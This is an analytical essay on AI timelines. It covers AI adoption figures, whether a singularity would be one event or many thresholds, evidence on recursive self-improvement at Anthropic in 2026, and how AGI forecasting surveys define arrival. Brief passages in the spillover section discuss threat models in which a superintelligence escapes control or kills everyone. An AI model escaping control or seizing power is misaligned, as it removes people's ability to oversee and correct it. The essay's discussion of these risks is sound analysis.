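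Among small businesses that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI in August 2026, up from 56% in 2024. Only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), and about three quarters of those using AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it. Owners who join a business course are probably keener on new methods than most, so the 86% is weak evidence about small businesses in general. The gap between 86% and 15% is more informative, because it shows that even these owners had mostly adopted AI without adapting their businesses to it, like the factory owners who attached electric motors to their old shafts.

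In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms surveyed by the Census Bureau said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Tabarrok points out that the answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

However, a firm's total employment can stay the same while it hires different people. In August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of payroll records called *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. One explanation is that AI can replace what graduates learn from textbooks more easily than what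 experienced workers learn on the job.

Another explanation is remote work. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, and employers may hire fewer beginners for them because novices are hard to train at a distance. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The Stanford economists tried to rule out such causes by comparing workers within the same firm, and reported that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole decline. But the occupations they compared differ in many ways besides exposure to AI, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. If AI is the cause, it has affected some occupations and age groups years before others, even within the same firm.

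### From uneven adoption to many singularities

The date on which someone adopts a technology is a poor guide to the date on which they can no longer follow it. So if the singularity is a failure of understanding, it is a mistake to read these figures as a timetable in which it comes early for information companies, later for shops and much later for Nigerian farmers.

People often adopt technology late for reasons unrelated to understanding it. A clinic may be unable to afford an AI system, or a regulator may not have approved it. The North Carolina mills without power lines faced a similar constraint. Two firms with equally capable managers could adopt AI ten years apart because they operate under different laws, so we can't infer what managers understand from when their firms adopt it.

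Adoption can also remain predictable while it happens. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of American firms planned to use AI within six months, and the share that did so by the end of June matched those plans, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 21.7% did in the survey for late June. Firms as a group could evidently still foresee how many of them would use AI, but these figures don't show whether they could foresee what it would do to their business. In 1919, someone with two figures and a logistic curve could have predicted how much factory machinery would run on electricity ten years later, but not what the factories would look like.

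Heavy users of AI may also lose track of their own software before non-users do. At the software company that set out to double its output, people reviewed a smaller share of the code changes as developers relied more on AI. A company that has never used AI may still have someone who has read every line of its much smaller program.

An observer who can follow faster change may still lose track first if she is closer to its source. Suppose the AI researcher can follow a pace of change 16 times today's, and the pace in her laboratory doubles every year. She will reach her threshold in four years. The villagers can follow only four times today's pace, but the pace of the changes that reach them doubles every five years, so they will reach their threshold in ten years.

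Uneven adoption supports the idea of many thresholds in a more limited way. If the pace of change differs from place to place, people with the same ability to understand it will reach their thresholds at different times, so the dates depend partly on where people are and partly on what they can follow. If the singularity means very fast progress, the relevant date is when output or invention speeds up. Electrification suggests that such dates can be close together even when adoption is spread over decades.

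All of this assumes that people who do not use a technology experience slower change than those who do. For the villagers, this is true only until AI changes the price of their crops, the jobs their children can find or the decisions of a government they depend on.

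## The case for a single event

The villagers in the earlier example may never use AI, but they could still lose the ability to plan if AI halved the price of their crops or crippled the bank that holds their savings. People who expect one singularity for everyone think something like this will soon happen to the villagers. They argue that the singularity has a single cause and therefore a single date, that change will then become so fast that everyone loses track at almost the same time (compression), and that the effects will spread to people who never adopt AI (spillover).

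### One cause, one date

In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky listed several "facts" about the singularity, by which he meant informed guesses. The first was "It happens to everyone and it will happen to us." By "everyone" he meant every intelligent species in the universe, not every person. But he called singularities "rapid and complete", so he did not expect part of a species to escape. He allowed for a slower first stage, which he called the "Horizon" and which could last a generation. The next stage would begin when an AI system started to rewrite itself, and it might be over in a fraction of a second.

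At the time, Yudkowsky welcomed this. He wrote that his first allegiance was to the singularity rather than to humanity, because he thought a superintelligence would be better at working out what is good. In essays from 2008, he treated this early trust in superintelligence as a grave mistake. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argued that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, and that governments should agree to prevent anyone from building one. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about whether the event would be good, but he still expected it to affect everyone.

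The argument from a single cause doesn't depend on either of his predictions about the outcome. On 2 December 1942, physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a reactor they had built. Each splitting atom caused slightly more than one other to split. The public didn't learn of it until 1945, but it still happened on that date. On this view, the first self-sustaining intelligence explosion will also have a single date, whether or not anyone notices it at the time.

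*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that resembles the one for a chain reaction. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and computing power. The paper's model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, this efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

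The condition is about how much faster people and AI systems discover new improvements when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If discovery speeds up by less than 1%, the growth rate of efficiency keeps falling. If it speeds up by exactly 1%, efficiency grows exponentially, and if it speeds up by more, the growth rate keeps rising.

Two effects determine the figure. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with research. Suppose past discoveries contribute 0.3%, 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%, adding another 0.6%. The total is 0.9%, so progress fades unless someone adds researchers or chips. If AI then becomes slightly more useful, so that each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.4%, the total reaches 1.1% and progress accelerates by itself.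 AI could therefore improve gradually and still pass a sharp threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues use the model to correct Good, who thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. It might not follow if each improvement made the next much harder to find. The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised a different doubt in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant, but it can't build a mind more intelligent than its own. Humans may be unable to do so either, or may build a more intelligent mind that can't build one that surpasses it.

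Even if an explosion begins, people may disagree about which event marks its start. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two members of the economists' team point out that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for AI that develops without human help. Feedback from AI to AI development began years ago, but AI does not yet develop without human help.

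An acceleration can also stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that process, training would still need half as much computing power as before, and progress would slow until AI could help with the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. If there were several, historians could date the singularity from the first spurt or from the one that did not stop, and people living through a spurt could not tell whether it would stop.

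The first acceleration would not necessarily change life outside the laboratory either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, because AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. In that case, the researcher in the earlier example might be working during an intelligence explosion while the hospital still had the same trouble with its appointments system.

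Kelly thought nobody would notice such a transition from within. He imagined a caveman telling his companions that they are talking, and the companions not understanding him. Kelly rejected the singularity as a discrete event for this reason, but he also believed a real shift to a new level was coming. An event that people can recognise only afterwards may still have a single date. But nobody would have lost track of events on that date, so if the singularity means a loss of understanding, the argument from a single cause also needs compression or spillover.

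### Compression

Suppose that the pace of change is *C*₀ today and grows exponentially, so that after *t* years it is *C*₀e^(*gt*). Someone who can follow a pace of up to *L* loses track when *C*₀e^(*gt*) = *L*. Taking logarithms gives the threshold date:

*t* = ln(*L*/*C*₀)/*g*.

If one person's limit is ten times another's, their dates are ln(10)/*g*, or about 2.3/*g*, years apart. This is the earlier formula, *D* × log₂ *r*, written with a growth rate instead of a doubling time. At *g* = 0.1, when the pace doubles about every seven years, the gap is 23 years. At *g* = 1, when it doubles about every eight months, the gap is 2.3 years. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured a comprehension limit in these units and a single number cannot describe everything a person has to follow.

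The formula also holds only if limits stay fixed. If everyone's limit grows at a rate *h*, perhaps because people use AI to help them understand AI, then *g* − *h* replaces *g*. With *g* = 1 and *h* = 0.9, a tenfold difference in limits again puts two dates 23 years apart. If *h* is at least as large as *g*, nobody who can keep up today will ever lose track. Very fast change therefore brings thresholds together only if it far outpaces the growth of people's understanding.

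People's limits may also grow at different rates. Suppose *g* = 1 and two people can both follow ten times today's pace. If the first person's limit stays the same, she will lose track in 2.3 years. If the second person's limit grows at a rate of 0.8, he will keep up for 11.5 years. Better tools for understanding could therefore cause people who start with the same limit to lose track at different times.

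Steady exponential growth has no natural date for a singularity. Kelly pointed out that an exponential curve on an ordinary graph seems to shoot upwards at its right-hand end, wherever the graph stops. He discussed "Countdown to Singularity", a chart of major events in history that ended 30 years before the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, the singularity seemed to be happening now. Kelly concluded that the singularity is "always near" and therefore meaningless.

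Since no point on the curve is special, the dates in the threshold model come entirely from people's limits. Kelly's argument therefore supports the many-thresholds view, although the thresholds may be close together if *g* is large.

His objection does not apply to growth that is faster than exponential. If the pace is *K*/(*T* − *t*), it rises without bound as *t* approaches *T*. The date *T* is a property of the curve, so it is the same for every observer. A person with limit *L* loses track at *T* − *K*/*L*, so people with high limits all lose track shortly before *T*. Yudkowsky's schedule of ever-shorter doublings fits this formula, with *K* and *T* both equal to four.

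The table compares the two kinds of growth. The runaway reaches infinity in year 20, and *K* is also set to 20 so that the runaway starts at today's pace.

| Limit, as a multiple of today's pace | Years until threshold, *g* = 0.1 | Years until threshold, *g* = 1 | Years until threshold, runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 2.3 | 18 |
| 100 | 46.1 | 4.6 | 19.8 |
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 6.9 | 19.98 |

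In the runaway, someone who can follow 100 times today's pace loses track about two months before someone who can follow 1,000 times today's pace. But someone who can follow only twice today's pace loses track eight years before someone who can follow ten times today's pace. The gaps shrink mainly among the most capable observers, so even a runaway could leave many ordinary people behind years before the experts.

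In a runaway, people whose limits grow by a fixed percentage each year still lose track, because the curve passes every finite limit before *T*. To keep up, they would need limits that ran away too, as those of Hutter's insiders do, since the insiders speed up together with their world.

The feedback loop determines which column applies. Suppose that each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of discovery by a fixed percentage, a common simplification that Cunningham and colleagues do not adopt. If that percentage is 1%, efficiency grows exponentially. If it is larger, efficiency reaches infinity in a finite time, and if it is 2%, the curve has exactly the form *K*/(*T* − *t*). In this simplified case, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is also the point at which the dates begin to crowd together, provided that the pace of change people face rises in step with algorithmic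 efficiency.

No real process reaches infinity. The physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford replied to Vinge in 1998 that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that such terms always exist. He meant that nothing works perfectly. Equipment and power supplies fail, and people who feel left behind may attack those who have pulled ahead.

Benford gave no equation, but a simple one produces the runaway curve if the pace *C* increases at a rate of *C*²/*K*. Subtracting a resistance of *bC*³ makes the curve level off at 1/(*bK*). With *K* = 20 and *b* = 0.001, the pace never exceeds 50 times today's, so anyone who can follow change at 100 times today's pace never loses track. With a weaker resistance of *rC*, the pace still runs away if it starts above *rK*. Benford was right that some resistive term can stop any runaway, but the resistance has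 to grow quickly enough as change speeds up.

Some of the resistance he expected already exists. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The level at which the curve flattened would also matter. If it flattened at 50 times today's pace, the pace would never become infinite, but anyone who can follow only 40 times today's pace would still be left behind.

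### Spillover

Compression concerns people who face the same pace of change. If people who don't use AI face slower change, they may keep their ability to plan long after heavy users lose theirs. But spillover could shorten that delay, because a technology can affect people who don't adopt it.

Markets are one way a technology can affect people who don't use it. English handloom weavers did not adopt the power loom, but it made cloth so cheap that by the 1840s few of them could make a living from weaving. If AI allowed a plantation overseas to grow the villagers' crop at half the cost, they would have to accept a lower price even if they had never seen the software. Markets can also transmit change faster than people can adjust to it. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, many American factory towns lost jobs to imports and had not replaced them a decade later. Cunningham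 and colleagues think such transitions may do more harm the faster they happen, and that laws and democratic procedures may lag behind.

AI can also threaten the security of people and countries that don't use it. A hospital that has never bought AI may run software in which an AI system can find a weakness, just as a country with no nuclear physicists can be the target of a nuclear weapon. One of the AI incidents of 2026 involved a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on which tens of millions of people depend whether or not they use AI. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a rapid acceleration could turn a small technical lead into a large difference in power. A government that was a few months behind might no longer be able to defend itself, even if its officials understood exactly what its rival had built.

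Loss of control is the most extreme way the singularity could be a single event. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill the villagers along with its developers. Someone who would otherwise have lost track in 2050 might die in 2030 with everyone else. The date of this event would depend on what the machine did, not on what anyone understood. The argument relies on disputed premises, above all that developers could not give a superintelligence safe goals and that nobody could contain it if they failed.

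The delay matters because it limits how far apart the dates can be on which different observers lose track. Suppose an AI researcher, a hospital and a village would lose track in 2028, 2035 and 2050 if each faced only the changes from its own use of AI. Suppose also that the effects reach everyone a fixed number of years after the first of these dates and are large enough to overwhelm them. Each observer then loses track on its own date or when the effects arrive, whichever is earlier. If the effects take two years to arrive, the dates become 2028, 2030 and 2030. If they take 20, the dates become 2028, 2035 and 2048.

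The delay is the longest possible gap between the first person to lose track and the last. If it is two years, it seems reasonable to speak of one event. If it is 20 years, a child could grow up between the first threshold and the last, and spillover changes only the village's date, by two years. Figures on the spread of technology do not settle how long the delay would be, because they record when people adopt a technology, not when it first affects them.

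The delay also depends on the route. A cyberattack can spread in hours and a financial panic in days, whereas a new crop variety takes at least a season to affect prices. An industry's decline may take years to reach people who sell to its workers. An effect that reaches someone also does not always overwhelm her. A farmer who is used to bad years may be able to plan for a 10% fall in prices without knowing that AI caused it. If many of the effects are this manageable, the calculation overstates the case for a single event.

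Benford expected the singularity to have little effect on most people, who would not take part and would barely be aware of it if a small group moved beyond their view. But he also thought this group would have to protect its physical needs from everyone else, and that the real change would happen where the two came into contact. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that most people would barely notice.

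In the same 1998 discussion, the philosopher Max More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI but doubted that superintelligence would follow immediately, since human-level minds had studied intelligence for a long time without raising their own to a higher level. He also thought that even very fast minds would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

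More also argued that even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects would be gradual. It would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, so it would have to work mostly at their pace. As it became part of the economy, it would speed up everything else a little. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough for productivity to improve visibly.

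Events since then have supported part of More's argument. Demirer and colleagues, for example, found that AI increased the writing of code far more than the release of finished software, which still depended on people. But More's claim that a few superintelligences would make little difference is less convincing, because once a company has trained an AI model, it can run many copies, as Sumner did with Claude.

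More's argument works best for spillover through markets. A company that wants to sell a new drug must wait for trials, regulators and doctors, and it earns nothing from people who cannot afford the drug. Cunningham and colleagues add that even small obstacles to selling AI models would delay further progress in AI, since developers use revenue and investment to buy more chips. But an attacker does not need the victim's cooperation, and neither would an AI system that had escaped control. More's surge is therefore the better description if most of the effects arrive through trade, while a short delay is much more plausible if they arrive through conflict or loss of control.

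He also thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or centuries. Some later forecasts are much shorter. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* summarizes one by Tom Davidson, with a median of 2.9 years between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them.

### The feedback loop in late 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress had become self-sustaining. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

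The economists estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. The economists consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and even 9% would be too low.

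Both numbers are uncertain. The 15% condition is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. If they improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, the condition falls to about 7%, and the 9% gain would meet it. But the condition rises if research effort has been growing faster than they assumed. It may well have been, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The gain per point is an average since early 2025, and the economists think it has been increasing.

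METR published more direct evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

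METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Lorica explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Most of the tests have clear answers, so they are better evidence of a narrow acceleration than of a broad one.

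In the threshold model, if AI capability grew 1.9 times as fast and the pace of change people face followed it, the gaps between their dates would shrink by almost half. This could happen without a runaway. For the acceleration to be self-sustaining, the growth rate would have to keep rising even if Anthropic stopped adding researchers and chips, and METR's comparison of two periods cannot show whether it would.

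Employees' estimates have risen even faster. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain staff had reported with an earlier model a few months before. By the standard of Cunningham and colleagues, a doubling would meet the 15% condition only if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than the earlier one. Such reports are also unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower.

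Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points to the redactions and to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public later in November. A company about to sell shares gains if investors believe its progress is accelerating. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the details would have helped other developers go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and noted its finding that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training models.

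Other evidence points less clearly to a runaway. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability, including one, *K*/(*T* − *t*), that goes to infinity at time *T*. Three of the measures had sped up, and a pair of straight lines fit those three best, with one line for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique can cause a change like that without any feedback from AI to AI research. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed experiments on systems that modify themselves and concluded that some can improve how they make later improvements in limited settings, but that no study had yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

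Some observers expect the threshold soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. The two members of the economists' team were more cautious in their July note for METR. They found no overwhelming reason to expect an acceleration to fizzle out, and could not rule out a long and rapid one.

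Even people with access to the same internal data can disagree about whether AI has passed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public had even less evidence. Mowshowitz observed that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration became clear only when models that nobody outside the company could use were included.

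## What survey and forecasting questions count as arrival

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, usually give a single year. AI will not reach human level in every kind of work at the same time, so whoever writes the question has to choose which point in a range of dates to ask about. That choice can affect the answer more than anything the forecasters believe about AI.

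Suppose AI becomes able to do the work as well and as cheaply as a competent professional in five sectors, one each in 2028, 2030, 2034, 2041 and 2060. Three forecasters who agree on all five dates could still give arrival years up to 32 years apart. One who counts the first sector as arrival would say 2028, one who requires most sectors would say 2034, and one who requires all five would say 2060.

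A revised forecast for one sector also changes some of these dates more than others. If the slowest sector slips from 2060 to 2090, the last date moves by 30 years and the average of the five dates by six, while the first and middle dates don't change. The middle date also depends on whether the forecaster counts workers or sectors. If the 2028 sector employs more than half of all workers, AI can do most people's work in 2028 but the work of most sectors only in 2034.

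Uncertainty pushes the first and last dates further apart. If a forecaster gives each of the five sectors an independent 50% chance of reaching the standard by 2040, there is a 97% chance that at least one will have reached it by then (1 − 0.5⁵) and a 3% chance that all five will have (0.5⁵). For an even chance that all *n* sectors have reached it, each needs a probability of 0.5^(1/*n*), which is 87% for five sectors and 99.3% for a hundred. In reality, one breakthrough can help many sectors, so their chances are not independent and the effect would be smaller. But someone who considers every occupation equally easy to automate should still give a later date for all of them than for a typical one.

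### The first system anywhere

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about a first system. The easier one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in January 2020. The criteria in an early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, describe a single "unified" program that can pass four tests:

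- convince judges that it is human, in a test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs
- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reading
- do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

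All four criteria had to be "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". The answer is the date on which someone first publicly describes a system that meets them. If people dispute whether it does, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

A laboratory could announce the system without releasing it, and the date of arrival would still be the day of the announcement. But someone has to run the tests. The Loebner contest has not taken place since 2019, and AI companies have little commercial reason to train their best models on a video game from 1984. Forecasters therefore have to predict both what AI can do and whether anyone will demonstrate it on these tests.

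The harder question, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is a prediction market that copies the Metaculus criteria. It requires tasks "completable by at least some humans", a much higher bar than the abilities of a typical graduate. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and sound to try to expose it as a machine. It must also answer expert questions in many fields, write programs and control a robot that can assemble a model car from written instructions. The question resolves when a single system anywhere has all these abilities, so if robots remain clumsy, it could stay open for years after AI has taken over most office work.

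The median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025 and 17 October 2027 two months later. Records from 2026 differ, with one copy of the site's question list showing 3 September 2027 and another, dated 26 July 2026, showing 23 August 2028. The median for the first general system was June 2033 in October 2025 and, according to a page saved by Longterm Wiki, September 2032 in March 2026. The same two copies of the list show 8 November 2030 and October 2032, respectively.

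In both records, the date for the harder question has moved closer, while forecasters have kept weakly general AI roughly one to two years away even as a year passed. The gap between the two medians has shrunk from five years and eight months in October 2025 to between three and a little over four years.

At one point, traders on Manifold put the expected year for the first general system at 2036. An expected year is an average over possible dates, so a small chance of a very late arrival pushes it later, just as the slowest sector did in the example. A median would not move in the same way, so the two figures could differ by several years even if the traders and the Metaculus forecasters held the same beliefs.

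### When most of a panel agrees

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, asks about an unusual kind of middle date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced FRI's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The panel, known as LEAP, also includes superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events in many fields.

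In the April and May 2026 survey, LEAP panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly. It must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks "in every primarily non-physical occupation".

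Under this definition, AI has to reach the standard in the slowest office occupation, and the median panelist has to be convinced that it has. If the five sectors were all office work, the definition would put AGI in 2060, or later if the panel took time to notice. The 90% rule makes the date earlier than requiring every task would, because AI can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and still qualify. A footnote to the same post describes the question more loosely, as the first year in which a commercial system beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Under that description, one occupation where AI lags might not delay AGI.

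The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100. If they do, experts expect the agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These years leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Someone who held the experts' median views would therefore give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of the remaining 80%. Her overall probability would reach 50% only when the probability conditional on the panel agreeing this century reached 62.5%. If that conditional probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

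Relying on panelists' opinions caused confusion in an earlier survey, which asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert answered 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. The institute changed the report after a reader of its *Introducing LEAP* objected. If the panel splits 23 to 77 in 2030, everyone who answered 23% will have been right, whatever AI has done. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for a probability, but it is still the probability that particular people will agree.

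This makes FRI's date the closest of any in these surveys to an observer-relative one. It is the median of the dates on which each panelist would agree that AGI exists, so a panel of hospital managers could produce a different year from the same events. But these are dates of recognition, and someone can recognise AGI while still understanding events well enough to plan.

AI researchers already differ widely on when they recognize AGI as having arrived. In the first nine days of October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 of them about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought nobody could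 ever build it. If each is right about when they will be convinced, a majority will agree that AGI exists by some point between late 2029 and late 2031, but the whole group never will.

The poll's sample is small, and its definition is far easier to meet than FRI's. But the poll also asked about recursive self-improvement, which supporters of the single-event view treat as that event, with one date for everybody. About a quarter of the researchers said AI could already do it, and 35% said it would take between three and 25 years.

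### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks when machines will be able to do the last of the tasks or occupations that humans do. One question asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, without help, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another asks about the full automation of labour, when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

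Surveyed researchers have consistently predicted that full automation will come later than HLMI. It should come no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the combined forecasts of 352 researchers in 2016 gave an even chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, both dates were earlier but still 69 years apart.

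AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports dates of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, 56 years apart.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Gap in years | Wait for full automation as a multiple of the wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
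| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 (published 2026) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation has nearly halved in years since 2022. It has still grown as a ratio, because the wait for HLMI has shrunk proportionally more than the wait for full automation.

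Researchers answered the newest survey in December 2024, before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later models. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less in these venues. If people with access to unreleased models expect faster progress, including more of them would probably have produced earlier dates.

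### How the wording changes the year

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations as a framing effect, in which the way a question is put changes how people answer. Grace and colleagues could not say what caused the gap but pointed to several differences between the questions besides their definitions. Only the HLMI question told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about full automation had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

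That exercise may have led them to answer about a different part of the spread. A researcher who has just named priest or judge as the last occupation will have it in mind when she dates the automation of all occupations. Someone asked about "every task" may think of typical tasks, such as writing a report, and give a date closer to the middle. In the five-sector example, the first researcher would answer 2060 and the second 2034, although both were asked for the last date.

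The surveys also vary how they ask for probabilities. Some ask researchers for the year by which HLMI has a given chance of being feasible, and others ask for the chance that it will be feasible by a given year. Answers to the second version tend to imply later dates, and neither version is obviously better.

AI Impacts then has to turn thousands of answers into one date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the two steps, both of which require judgement. The analyst fits a smooth curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each researcher supplies, then combines the curves. AI Impacts usually reports the year in which the average of the curves reaches 50%. If four researchers out of ten give HLMI a 90% chance by 2050 and the other six give it 20%, the average is 48%, almost an even chance, though most of the ten think HLMI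 unlikely by then. The median answer would be 20%.

### Does slow adaptation explain the gap?

The 56 years could be the time society will need to adapt to machines that can already do everything. A hospital might have an AI system that can do every task a radiologist does and still employ radiologists for decades, because patients want them or the law requires them. The 2016 survey's question about full automation emphasised the consequences for employment, which may have made researchers think of such obstacles.

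The length of the gap is also plausible by historical standards, since American factories took decades to switch to electric motors. Economists expect people to keep working for some time alongside very capable AI. In a study described in Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, economists considered a scenario in which AI could do years of research in days by 2030. Even in that scenario, they expected 59.3% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2030, compared with about 61.9% at the time of the study.

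In the full text of both questions, AI Impacts asks researchers when machines could feasibly do the work, not when they will replace workers. It instructs them to ignore adoption and leave out any part of a job where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Researchers who followed these instructions cannot have included slow adaptation in their forecasts. Some may have ignored the instructions, but nobody has measured how many.

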